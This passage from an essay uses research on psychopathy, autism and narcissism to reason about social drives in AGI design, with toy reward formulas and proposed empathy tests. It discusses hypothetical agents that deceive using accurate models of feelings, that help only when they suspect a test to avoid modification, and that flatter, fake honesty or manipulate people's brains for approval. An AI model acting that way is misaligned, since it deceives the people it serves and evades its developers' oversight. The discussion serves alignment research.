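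Gillespie and Abu-Akel cite a review of reviews, covering about 77,000 people, that found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathic traits and dangerousness. The traits therefore help somewhat in predicting violence, but this does not refute Larsen, who compares people with the diagnosis to other offenders, because the review also included people outside prisons and clinics. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation, far too little to justify treating an individual as dangerous.

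Of the three experiments, Meffert's is the most vulnerable to this dispute because its conclusions rest entirely on a small imaging study. Drayton and Blair measured behaviour, so null results from brain scans do not count against them, but doubts about the checklist still apply because both used it to form their groups. Larsen's case is strongest against the idea of a distinct type of person with a broken brain. An AI designer does not need that idea, because the template is useful as long as an agent could represent another's suffering accurately and give it little or no weight.

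### Two ways to be indifferent

The toy formula can produce such an agent in at least two ways. The agent can have a weak drive, like the low-arousal agent whose sympathy for a friend in pain was −0.15 instead of −3. Or it can have an ordinary drive but rarely attend to people unless someone tells it to. If it registers a person in pain 5% of the time, so that p is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, its average sympathy is also 0.05 × (−3) = −0.15.

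| Agent | Can it say what the friend feels? | Sympathy when told to attend | Average sympathy when left alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Weak drive | Yes | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Rarely attends | Yes | −3 | −0.15 |

All three agents can answer a question about what a friend feels. If a developer told each agent to attend to the friend and could measure its reward, the measurement would reveal the weak drive, but the agent that rarely attends would look normal. Only the last column shows both faults.

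These agents would need different repairs. Strengthening the drive would help the first, but even a much stronger drive would leave the second indifferent in 95% of cases. It might also make the second agent go to extremes for the few people whose pain it noticed.

The human cases could also mislead a developer about what to look for. People with high psychopathy scores often get into trouble because they are impulsive, easily bored and careless about consequences. Byrnes attributes sociopaths' laziness and impulsivity to low arousal, the particular way sociopathy arises in human brains, and draws no broader lesson from them. The "ruthless sociopath" AGI he warns about would lack social drives without having these traits. It could be patient, hardworking and polite as long as that served its plans, so it might never show the behaviour that most often brings people with psychopathy to a court's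 attention.

### Proposals for machines

Some writers on AI safety have turned these experiments into design rules. One rule would require an agent to predict how each action it considers will affect other people and to include that prediction in its decision, with no option to skip this step. This is meant to make perspective-taking as automatic for the agent as altercentric interference suggests it is for most people. A second rule is that the agent should learn from punishment as reliably as from reward.

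The first rule would repair the agent that rarely attends, because it would fix p at 1 whenever people were involved. It would not repair the agent with the weak drive, which could even use accurate predictions of other people's feelings to deceive them. The rule is therefore safe only if the predictions also affect the reward in the right direction and with enough weight. As for the second rule, Byrnes doubts that people become considerate mainly because others scolded or punished them. He expects that a child strongly disposed to psychopathy would develop it even in a community that used only praise.

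Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that research on artificial empathy will encourage sociopathic behaviour because it has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotions and neglected affect. They would make machines vulnerable, so that things could go well or badly for the machine itself. The machine would then have feelings of its own to draw on in understanding others, as would an agent with Byrnes's circuit. But the men in Decety's study responded normally when they imagined being hurt themselves, so having such responses does not guarantee having them when someone else is hurt.

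The experiments are harder to turn into tests than into rules. Blair's game is easy to adapt, since a developer could count an agent's passive avoidance errors and see whether they fall as the penalty grows. Drayton's task depends on reaction times, which mean little for software. A developer might instead check whether the viewpoint of a person irrelevant to the task changes what the agent computes, but would have to know where in the network to look.

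### Help that costs something

Current language models are good at working out what people feel, which is the easiest ability to measure. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, and the models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. Such a score shows that a model has a good estimate of e, but not whether it gives that estimate any weight when it acts, just as a prisoner's score on the eyes test did not indicate his score on the checklist.

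A test that instructs an agent to empathise has the same weakness. Suppose a developer asks an agent to imagine how a customer feels about losing £2,000 and to write her a kind reply. The request directs the agent's attention to the customer and makes kindness the goal of the task. An agent with no concern for her could do both perfectly just to complete the task.

Keysers and Gazzola's suggestion about costly helping is a better starting point. The Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience (2018) describes an experiment by Selene Gallo in which participants watched someone receive a swat on the hand and could give up money to reduce the person's pain. The amount they gave up was a measure of their concern.

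With an agent, the developer could vary how much reward it loses by helping a friend in pain. If the loss is 1, the ordinary agent still gains by helping, because doing so ends a punishment of 3. The agent with the weak drive would end a punishment of only 0.15, so it would help only if the loss were smaller than that. The agent that rarely attends would accept the full loss in about one case in twenty and ignore the rest. To tell these agents apart reliably, the developer would need more than one trial, but a few hundred with different losses would be enough.

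Gallo's participants still had to decide each time how much to help, which drew their attention to the pain. A test of propensity should keep the agent busy with something else when the chance to help arises. For example, it might be sorting invoices to a deadline and come across a message showing that an elderly customer has paid the same bill three times. Nobody has asked it to look for such mistakes, and reporting this one would make it miss the deadline.

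The test must also remove other reasons to help. An agent with a low w_S but a normal desire for approval might give up a lot to help in front of someone who would admire it. A capable agent might help whenever it suspected a test, because its developers would change it if it failed. The customer's problem must therefore look ordinary, and the agent must have no reason to expect thanks or think that anyone is checking.

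## Autism: caring about other people without readily inferring what they think

Writers on empathy often present autism as the reverse of psychopathy, a contrast that has some support but is too simple in both halves. On this account, autistic people are moved by other people's feelings but find it harder to work out what others think and feel. In the toy formula, autism would leave the weight on sympathy unchanged and make the estimates of other people's minds less accurate.

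Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social communication, along with strong interests, a preference for routine and often unusual sensitivity to sound, light or touch. Autistic people vary widely. Most of the experiments below tested adults of average or high intelligence, many of them diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now count as part of autism, so the results may not apply to autistic people with intellectual disabilities.

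### Reading feelings and sharing them

In 2008, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of empathy with the same pictures. Adults looked at photographs of people in emotional situations, named what the person was feeling, and rated how much they felt for that person. Those with Asperger syndrome named the feelings less accurately than the comparison group but reported about as much concern.

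The review *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that autistic people without intellectual disabilities have typical physical reactions to others' suffering, which supports the idea that concern for others is intact in autism. A stronger version of this idea, the "empathy imbalance hypothesis", is that autistic people have more affective empathy than usual and less cognitive empathy.

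Other results point the opposite way. In *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment in adults*, autistic adults reported weaker emotional reactions to moral dilemmas than the comparison group, and were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Evidence on cognitive empathy is mixed too. According to *The effects of context processing on social cognition impairments in adults*, adults with Asperger syndrome have trouble with stories about tactless remarks, but several studies found that they read mental states from photographs of eyes as well as other people do.

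Some of this disagreement may come from alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia estimated that about half of autistic people have it, compared with about 5% of others. Someone with alexithymia might react physically to another person's pain and still report feeling very little.

Geoffrey Bird and colleagues tested this in 2010 by scanning autistic and non-autistic adults while another person received painful stimulation. Activity in the insula, which responds to one's own pain and to other people's, was lower in participants with more alexithymia. Autism made no difference when the groups had similar levels of alexithymia. If this result is right, researchers who compare autistic and non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia can mistake its effects for those of autism.

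Autistic traits and alexithymia can even have opposite effects. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* found that autistic adults answered sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did because two tendencies cancelled out. Those with more autistic traits were more distressed and less willing to sacrifice someone, while those with more alexithymia felt less concern for the victim and were more willing. Ng, Ong and Gawronski (2024), in *Empathy, Trait Autism and Alexithymia, and Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, studied 964 people and also found that alexithymia helped predict moral judgments, even after accounting for both kinds of empathy. However, they found that people with more autistic traits gave more weight to the greater good. The role of alexithymia is therefore better supported than any general claim about autism and sacrifice.

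Alexithymia also fits Byrnes's circuit. If the predictor used to infer other people's feelings had learned poorly from the agent's own body, the agent would misjudge its own states and make similar errors about everyone else's. A designer who saw only the errors about other people might look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Beliefs that nobody asks about

The usual test of mental-state inference is the false-belief task. Someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and another person moves it while they are gone. The participant must predict where the first person will look when they return, based on what that person believes rather than what the participant knows. Most autistic adults of average intelligence pass this test.

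Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2009) tested whether adults anticipate what someone with a false belief will do without being asked about it. Adults watched a film in which an actor saw a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While the actor was looking away, the puppet took the ball. The actor then turned back, and an eye tracker recorded where viewers looked before she reached for a box. Non-autistic adults tended to look at the box where she would wrongly expect the ball. Adults with Asperger syndrome did not, although they had passed ordinary false-belief tests. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults could work out a false belief when asked but did not do so spontaneously. This gap resembles the one between ability and propensity in psychopathy.

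This conclusion is now less secure, because the method works unreliably even in people without autism. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat four influential experiments that used anticipatory looking to measure belief tracking. Only one replicated, and its effect disappeared when the researchers removed confounding factors from the design. Participants who did well on one version were no more likely to do well on another. If the task does not reliably detect spontaneous belief tracking in the general population, a failure to detect it in a small autistic group is hard to interpret.

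It is also uncertain whether success on explicit tasks reflects ordinary understanding, because some autistic adults may have learned verbal strategies for finding the right answer. In The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism*, psychiatry professor Raphael Bernier said that a later experiment could not show whether the adults understood false beliefs or had learned how to solve the tasks.

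### Misunderstanding in both directions

All these tests measure how well people understand non-autistic minds. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, objected to this in a 2012 paper on what he called the "double empathy problem". He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both contribute to the failure. They experience the world differently, so neither can safely use their own reactions as a guide to the other's. Because non-autistic people are the majority, their misreadings usually go unnoticed, while researchers record autistic people's misreadings as a deficit.

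There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In a 2016 experiment by Rosanna Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic adults moved triangles to act out mental states such as coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the intended states when an autistic person had made the animation.

If Milton is right, autistic people should also understand one another well. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by passing a story along chains of eight people. All-autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost more. But the experiment had only nine chains. In a larger study of 311 people, which Crompton and colleagues published in 2025, mixed chains passed on information as well as the others. The first half of Milton's argument is therefore better supported than the idea that people communicate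 better within their own group.

If reading another person's mind depends on being similar to them, misreading someone does not necessarily mean that part of the reader's mind is broken. An AGI with Byrnes's circuit would interpret people through its own feelings, and its body, history and needs would differ from most people's far more than an autistic person's do. It could therefore misread people even if every part of the circuit worked as intended, and its developers would probably misread it too.

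### Sugar in the chemical plant

Some of the clearest evidence on how autistic people use information about other minds comes from moral judgments about accidents. In one story from a task developed by the psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues, Grace and a friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace goes to pour some coffee, and her friend asks for sugar. There is a container of white powder by the coffee machine, and Grace puts some in her friend's cup.

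The story has four versions, because the container is labelled either "sugar" or "toxic" and the powder in it is either sugar or a deadly poison. Grace believes the label in every version.

| | Friend is fine | Friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Harmless act | Accident |
| Grace believes it is poison | Failed attempt | Intentional harm |

Participants rate how morally permissible Grace's action was, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). In two of the four cases, the failed attempt and the accident, intention and outcome conflict, so the rating shows how much weight a person gives to each. Most adults judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident, but they still rate an accident as less permissible than a harmless act.

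Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, gave 24 such stories to 13 autistic adults and 15 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults had an average IQ of 120 and had already completed a false-belief test about as quickly and accurately as a comparison group.

The two groups gave similar ratings to harmless acts, failed attempts and intentional harm, but the autistic adults rated accidents as less permissible than the non-autistic adults did. Because of this difference, their average rating across all stories in which the character meant no harm was 4.59, compared with 5.54 for the non-autistic adults. The non-autistic adults clearly rated accidents as more permissible than failed attempts, while the autistic adults did not reliably distinguish between the two.

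Moran and colleagues interpret this as a difficulty in mental-state inference that ordinary tests miss. But each story states what Grace believes, and the text stayed on the screen while participants gave their ratings, so they had little to infer and did not have to remember the story. The autistic participants seem to differ in how they use the belief, particularly in how much it offsets their reaction to a death. Young children show a similar gap between understanding a belief and using it to judge someone. Four-year-olds can often pass a false-belief test, yet they judge someone who accidentally sends a lost traveller the wrong way to be naughtier than someone who tries to mislead the traveller and fails. Between the ages of about 5 and 11, children become more willing to excuse accidents.

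Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the harsher ratings are not errors. One could reasonably ask whether a visitor to a chemical plant should assume that a white powder is sugar. A participant who understood what Grace believed could still blame her for being careless, and the experiment did not ask participants about carelessness.

### How well the finding holds up

*Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) found a similar but weaker result. Autistic participants blamed people somewhat more for accidents and somewhat less for intentional harm than non-autistic participants did. The difference for accidents was reliable only by a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in just one direction. The autistic participants seem to have distinguished less between accidental and intentional harm, rather than being harsher in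 general.

The same participants read the stories in a brain scanner. In three separate experiments, Koster-Hale and colleagues found that accidents and intentional harm produced different patterns of activity in non-autistic adults' right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that is active when people think about others' beliefs. People whose patterns differed more also rated the two kinds of harm more differently. The researchers found no such difference in 16 autistic adults. This supports the idea that the autistic group processed intentions differently, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a small effect.

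Not every study finds a difference. In *Integrating intention and context* (2012), adults with Asperger syndrome and a comparison group gave similar ratings in all four cells. When researchers made the task easier to follow, autistic children also mostly blamed the character who tried to do harm and excused the one who caused it by accident. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of moral decisions in autism in *Morality in autism spectrum disorder* (2019) and described their findings as diverse. They suggest that future research use a framework that does not start by assuming a deficit.

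How a story describes the harm may explain some of the variation. *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* (Fittipaldi, Armony and colleagues, 2023) asked 30 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults to rate from 1 to 9 how much punishment the characters in stories deserved. About half of each group read the stories in plain language, and the others read about the same injuries and deaths in graphic language meant to upset them.

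When accidents were described in plain language, the two groups punished them about equally. When the descriptions were graphic, the autistic participants punished accidents more than the non-autistic participants did. Graphic language made the non-autistic participants harsher only toward people who had meant to do harm.

An inability to represent innocent intentions would hardly explain this, since the intention was the same in both versions. Fittipaldi and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants reacted strongly to the victim's suffering and made less use of the other person's intention. On this account, the harsh judgments come partly from caring about the victim, which fits the usual contrast with psychopathy. But only 15 autistic people read each version, and the researchers measured neither empathy nor alexithymia, so they could not check directly whether the most affected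 participants were those who felt the most.

The pattern is not specific to autism. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* found that young people raised in institutions judged accidents to be worse than failed attempts. Those who had more trouble inferring mental states tended to condemn accidents more. By contrast, *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* used a German version of the coffee story and similar stories, and concluded that people with schizophrenia still took intentions into account.

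### The same stories in other groups

Young has given these stories to two other groups, and each differed from its comparison group in only one cell.

*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) tested nine people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, seven people with brain damage elsewhere, and eight healthy people. The nine judged accidents much as the others did but were far more lenient toward failed attempts to harm someone. All nine rated trying and failing to poison someone as more permissible than poisoning someone by mistake.

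They still rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, so they took some account of the intention. Young and colleagues suggest that these patients understood that Grace wanted to kill her friend but did not have the usual emotional reaction to an intention that caused no harm. When the friend did die, the patients had a concrete harm to react to, and their judgments were ordinary.

*Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 prisoners who scored at least 30 on the Psychopathy Checklist with 25 who scored 20 or less. All were white men in one Wisconsin prison. The two groups' average ratings of moral permissibility were almost identical except for accidents.

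| Average rating (7 = permissible) | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless act | 6.02 | 6.17 |
| Accident | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| Failed attempt | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Intentional harm | 1.40 | 1.37 |

When Grace meant no harm, the friend's death lowered the average rating by 2.18 points in the low group (6.02 − 3.84) and by 1.54 in the high group (6.17 − 4.63). Young and colleagues think men with high scores were less troubled by the death, so it counted less against Grace's innocent intention.

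The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant across participants. It was more consistent across stories, with the high group more lenient on 37 of the 48. But the same 20 men judged all the stories, so a few very lenient men could have produced much of that consistency. Judgments also varied widely between individuals. Given the averages and spread, a random man from the high group would rate accidents as more permissible than a random man from the low group about two times in three.

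The groups therefore differ from their comparison groups in distinct ways:

| Group | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults (Moran and colleagues) | Harsher | No clear difference |
| People with ventromedial damage | No clear difference | More lenient |
| Prisoners with high psychopathy scores | More lenient | No clear difference |

If the high-scoring prisoners were lenient because the victim's death mattered less to them, then the group with the least concern gave the most forgiving answer. If an AGI readily forgave honest mistakes, little concern about the damage could explain it as well as maturity could, though a developer would probably assume maturity.

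### An agent that judges by results

The inborn circuits Byrnes proposes do not receive beliefs as input. What someone believed when they caused harm can therefore affect a social drive only if the learned part of the brain infers that belief and the inference changes something the drive responds to. One possibility is the friend-or-enemy setting.

The rule for updating f in the amygdala template used a value, g, which was 1 after good treatment and −1 after betrayal. It left open what counts as betrayal. Suppose that the agent scores a person's intention and the outcome separately, with 1 for harmless and −1 for harmful, and combines them:

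g = q × intention + (1 − q) × outcome

Here q is the share of the weight that goes to intention. With a starting f of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, one event changes f as follows:

| Event | New f when q = 0.8 | New f when q = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless act | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accident | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Failed attempt | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Intentional harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agent with the low q punishes honest mistakes. After a clumsy friend causes four accidents in a row, its f for that friend falls to about −0.03, which makes them an enemy whose suffering it would enjoy. The agent also excuses failed attempts to harm it. If someone repeatedly tried and failed to sabotage it, its f for them would never fall below 0.4, and it would go on treating them as a friend.

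The two agents respond identically to harmless acts and intentional harm. These probably make up most of what happens in a laboratory, because people don't usually cause harm by accident or fail when they try to cause it. A developer could therefore watch the agent for months without seeing the difference.

A low q is not a model of autism, because the autistic adults in Moran's study condemned failed attempts as strongly as anyone else and so showed only half of this pattern. The other half, leniency toward failed attempts, resembles the judgments of people with ventromedial damage. Fittipaldi's results suggest that an agent whose q drops when the harm is vivid would be closer to the autistic case. Such an agent would treat a colleague fairly after reading a dry report that he had deleted the wrong files, but turn against him after watching the owner of the files break down in tears.

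Poor estimates of other minds can also misdirect kindness. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes "misguided sympathy", in which one person wants another to be in situations that the first person would enjoy, and he thinks it is more likely in someone who is socially inattentive. Suppose an agent with a strong desire for company looks after a recently widowed man and fills his week with visitors. He wants quiet and feels wretched (e = −2), but the agent judges by its own tastes and estimates that he is happy (e = 2). With the usual settings of w_S = 1, p = 1, f = 0.5 and a = 2, the agent receives a reward of 2, whereas an accurate estimate would have brought a punishment of 2.

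Strengthening this agent's sympathy would only lead it to invite more visitors. The man could correct it by complaining, but he might not want to seem ungrateful, and if he smiled politely at each guest, the agent would take that as confirmation that he wanted company. Milton's argument applies here, because an agent that assumes other minds are like its own will have the most trouble with the people who differ most from it. Asking people what they want and believing their answers would help more than stronger sympathy.

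### A cheap test that a capable agent could learn

The four combinations of intent and outcome make a convenient test for a designed agent. Moran's version used 24 short stories and a seven-point scale, and a developer could generate thousands of variations for almost nothing. The pattern of answers also helps locate a fault. Harsh ratings for accidents suggest that the agent gives innocent intentions too little weight, while lenient ratings for failed attempts suggest that it doesn't register bad intentions unless there is visible harm.

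Choosing the target is harder, because nobody knows how permissible an accident ought to be. Ordinary people disagree, and average ratings from the prisoners in the comparison group ranged from 1 to 6. It is easier to call it a fault when the agent prefers an attempted poisoning to an accidental one.

The more serious problem is that the stories state Grace's belief outright. An agent could pass by finding the sentence about what the character believes and basing most of its rating on that, without inferring anything or caring about anyone. Some autistic adults may likewise pass false-belief tests with learned strategies, but they have to build those strategies from their own experience. A language model can also learn from the published papers, which print the coffee story along with the usual answers.

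Results from language models suggest that a model can answer direct questions about beliefs correctly and still fail to use the answers. Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a set of standard tests, and GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs and hints. It did worse on stories about tactless remarks, where it did not give a definite answer about whether the speaker knew that the remark would hurt. When asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, it usually chose correctly.

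*SimpleToM* (2024), a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, comes closer to Moran's experiment. In one type of story, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. The questions are whether the shopper knows about the mould, what she will do next, and whether paying for the crisps was reasonable. GPT-4o answered nearly all the questions about knowledge correctly, but only about half of those about behaviour and fewer than a fifth of those about reasonableness. It often judged the shopper as if she knew what the reader knew. Its scores rose sharply when the researchers reminded it of its answer about what she knew.

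GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The gap is still instructive, because a developer who had asked only whether the shopper knew about the mould would have found almost nothing wrong. A model could also easily learn to recall each character's beliefs before judging them. It would then do well on both kinds of question, but its developers would have learned little about how it treats people when no one asks for a judgment.

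The experiments with people suggest ways to make the test harder to pass by following a rule. Following Fittipaldi, a developer could describe the same accident in plain and in graphic language and see whether the agent's judgment shifts. The developer could also replace the sentence stating a character's belief with evidence of it, such as a label she glanced at on her way past.

A better test would put the agent in the story. In one version, a colleague deletes a week of the agent's work because someone had labelled the folder "old copies". In another, a colleague knows what the folder contains and tries to delete it, but a backup saves the files. The developer would run all four versions, then give the agent an unrelated chance to help that colleague at some sacrifice to itself. An agent that had only learned the right thing to say about Grace might rate both colleagues correctly and then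 refuse to help the one who had made an honest mistake.

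## Narcissistic personality: wanting admiration without concern

An agent could care intensely about what people think of it but hardly at all about their well-being. In the toy formula, it would have a high weight on approval (w_A) and a low weight on sympathy (w_S). Research on narcissism, which seems the obvious human example, supports this pairing less clearly than the everyday meaning of the word suggests.

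### The disorder and the trait

Narcissistic personality disorder is diagnosed in people with a lasting pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy. *The dark side of empathy in narcissistic personality disorder* (di Giacomo, Andreini and colleagues, 2023) describes an overt form, which is mainly grandiose, and a covert form, with fears, hypersensitivity and dependence on others. The same person may switch between them. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* quotes newer criteria describing people who are very attuned to others' reactions, "but only if perceived as relevant to self". In the toy formula, such a person would follow m (how others feel about them) closely and pay little attention to e (how others feel).

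Psychologists also use "narcissism" for a trait that everyone has to some degree. A meta-analysis by Orth (2024) found that it typically declines with age, although people who score higher than their peers tend to remain higher.

The trait and the disorder may not be the same. In the comments under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes mentions that patients with the disorder score no higher than other people on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a common questionnaire. He thinks the disorder has more to do with self-esteem, because patients don't necessarily believe they are special, but feel terrible when they don't. Another possible explanation for the scores is that the questionnaire misses the covert form, since its questions are mostly about grandiosity. Either way, findings about students with high scores may not apply to patients.

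### Admiration and rivalry

In 2013, the psychologist Mitja Back and his colleagues proposed that people with high trait narcissism protect a grand view of themselves in two ways. They win admiration by being charming and showing their strengths, and they put down anyone who threatens that view, which Back calls rivalry. Admiration tends to bring social success, while rivalry tends to bring conflict. People who do a lot of one often do a lot of the other, but Back's questionnaire scores the two separately.

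Low empathy in narcissism is associated mainly with rivalry. *Exploring narcissism and human- and animal-centered empathy in pet owners* (Giacomin, Johnston and Legge, 2023) found that antagonistic owners had less empathy for both people and animals. Agentic extraversion, which is closer to admiration, had no relationship with empathy. Wanting admiration therefore doesn't seem to come with a lack of concern.

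In the toy formula, rivalry might be a friend-or-enemy setting, f, that drops easily. A negative f would make someone enjoy a rival's misfortune. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a surprising way that narcissism can allow for less biased*, participants high in rivalry were less unhappy than others about other people's bad experiences, but not happy about them. This fits an f near zero or a low w_S. In a second experiment, with 381 American adults, narcissistic participants who wrote about a time they had trusted someone scored higher on empathy than those who wrote about distrust. A short writing exercise could plausibly shift f, but it seems unlikely to change a built-in weight.

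### What patients feel

Ritter, Dziobek and colleagues (2010), in *Lack of empathy in patients with narcissistic personality disorder*, tested 47 inpatients with the disorder and 53 healthy people. They used the kind of photograph test that Dziobek had given to adults with Asperger syndrome. Participants named each feeling, learned the right answer, and then rated how much they shared the feeling and how much concern they felt. They also filled in a questionnaire about their general empathy.

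| Average score | Patients | Healthy people | Reliable difference? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Naming feelings in pictures | 22.5 | 21.8 | No |
| Concern for the person pictured (0–9) | 4.7 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Sharing the person's feeling (0–9) | 4.5 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Questionnaire: perspective-taking | 21.3 | 23.8 | Yes |
| Questionnaire: concern for others | 24.8 | 26.0 | No |

The patients named feelings as well as the other participants did but reported less concern. Misreading the pictures can't explain this, because everyone knew the right answer before rating their concern. The difference is moderate. Given the averages and spread, a random patient would report less concern than a random healthy person about 70% of the time.

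The questionnaire results were nearly the opposite. Patients described their concern for others as roughly normal and their perspective-taking as low. Ritter and colleagues point out that the perspective-taking items measure whether people try to see another's side, so low scores may reflect unwillingness. They think patients overestimate their own concern. However, patients also rated their own concern for the people in the pictures, so the contrast is between reactions to a particular person and a general description of oneself.

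The standard diagnostic interview did no better. Two interviewers agreed perfectly when they rated the same eight people for "lack of empathy". But across the patients, this rating was not reliably related to concern on the picture test, so interviewers can agree without measuring how much a person cares.

About 70% of the patients had a mood disorder and over half took antidepressants. Either might dull emotional reactions and so explain part of the result. A comparison group with borderline personality disorder also reported less concern than healthy people, so the finding is not specific to narcissism.

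It is also uncertain whether patients' cognitive empathy is fully normal. On questions about a 15-minute film, patients averaged 30.8 correct answers and the healthy group averaged 33.3. Ritter and colleagues attribute this difference to the patients who also had borderline personality disorder, because it was no longer reliable without them. But the remaining 22 patients still averaged only 31.1, so the difference may have become unreliable mainly because the sample was smaller. *Disturbed emotion recognition in patients with narcissistic personality disorder* (2012) compared 20 patients with two control groups of 20 and reported that the patients had trouble recognising emotions.

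### Unable or unwilling

Studies of the trait give a similar but weaker result. *Cold hearts and dark minds* found a correlation of −0.13 between narcissism and affective empathy, much weaker than psychopathy's, and a correlation close to zero between narcissism and cognitive empathy. A larger meta-analysis by Urbonaviciute and Hepper (2020) analyzed questionnaires and tasks separately. On tasks, grandiose narcissism had a correlation of −0.25 with affective empathy and only −0.05 with cognitive empathy. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Urbonaviciute and Hepper suggest that the capacity to understand others is more intact but that people may not always use it.

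The same may be true of affective empathy. Hepper, Hart and Sedikides (2014) had people watch a woman describe suffering domestic violence. Those high in narcissism ordinarily reported less empathy for her, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked everyone to imagine how she felt. People high in narcissism might say whatever makes them look good, so in another experiment the researchers measured heart rate and found a similar effect. Sedikides, Hart and Hepper conclude in a later review that people high in narcissism are capable of empathy and can therefore change.

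This resembles Meffert's result with offenders, in which telling them to empathise nearly removed the difference in brain responses. The evidence favours the view that people with narcissistic traits are unwilling, rather than unable, to empathise. The evidence is less clear for narcissistic personality disorder, because Ritter's patients reported less concern even when the test directed their attention to a person's feelings, although it did not tell them to empathise.

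### How approval could lead to honesty

Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that narcissistic personality disorder comes from unusually strong arousal when someone else pays attention to you. This would strengthen approval more than sympathy, as with Phoebe, his hypothetical example of a woman who reacts mainly to eye contact.

Byrnes does not regard a wish for approval as bad in itself. In *Social drives 2*, he traces both helpfulness and flattery to it, because people seek credit and avoid blame, which they may do by solving a friend's problem or by hiding it and telling the friend that all is well. The wish is strongest with important people. Byrnes considers himself frank, but says that when he meets a famous person he admires, he badly wants to please them on the spot.

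Approval can also lead to pride. People can get a little of its reward by imagining how a friend would react, and Byrnes suspects that many do this thousands of times a day. Over the years, what their friends admire becomes part of how they see themselves. Someone whose friends admire honesty may then enjoy being honest when nobody is watching.

Byrnes doesn't expect an ordinary reward signal to have this effect. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. He predicts the robot would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules". He can reward only the behaviour he sees, whereas Approval Reward also responds to the agent's own thoughts about what a friend would think.

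Even with Approval Reward, the agent might take pride in the wrong thing. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine expert. His friends might admire wine experts, or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and enjoy being like them. Byrnes calls the first route "person-first" and the second "desire-first".

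A designer using the person-first route would choose someone, say Hugh, whose approval the agent wants. Even if Hugh values honesty, his immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across, so Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The designer could try to stop the learning before the agent discovers deception, but this works only if the agent learns sincere honesty first, which Byrnes doubts.

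Byrnes expects that rewarding the agent for Hugh's immediate approval would produce flattery, and that rewarding it for his eventual approval would produce brainwashing. He prefers the desire-first route, in which the agent has an inborn dislike of confusion, comes to admire people who explain things clearly, and takes pride in doing the same. He concedes that this would copy part of his own temperament and that he is still hazy on how it works.

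### When nobody can catch the agent

Suppose a friend shows an agent a bad report. Flattery would earn the agent 2 points of approval and the truth would earn −1, but if the friend later discovers the lie, the agent loses 10. If the chance of discovery is c, flattery earns 2 − 10c on average, so telling the truth is the better choice only when c is above 30%. Pride adds a penalty, k, that the agent feels whenever it lies, even if nobody finds out. If discovery is impossible, the agent stays honest only if k is greater than 3.

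Byrnes's pessimist and optimist disagree about whether k would last. The pessimist thinks pride fades without occasional real experiences of approval and shame. If k starts at 4 and falls by 5% a month without them, it drops below 3 in the sixth month. The pessimist also points out that a powerful agent that wanted admiration could get far more of it by altering people's brains than by earning it.

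The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. This kind of pride gives them no reason to manipulate their audience, since a cartoon character doesn't exist. The optimist also argues that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. That is one debatable example, and Lee did not have absolute power. A better argument is that the fading may depend on some setting in the brain that a designer could change.

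Changing that setting has a drawback, though. If the agent keeps learning from people's approval, it will eventually meet situations in which they approve of the wrong things. If it stops, its pride stays attached to an old idea of honesty while its understanding of the world changes. For example, an agent that took pride in never stating a falsehood might learn to mislead people using only true statements. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution. He hopes that pride built by the desire-first route would last anyway. Human experience can't show whether it would, because nobody has ever had the power he is imagining.

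### An agent that flatters

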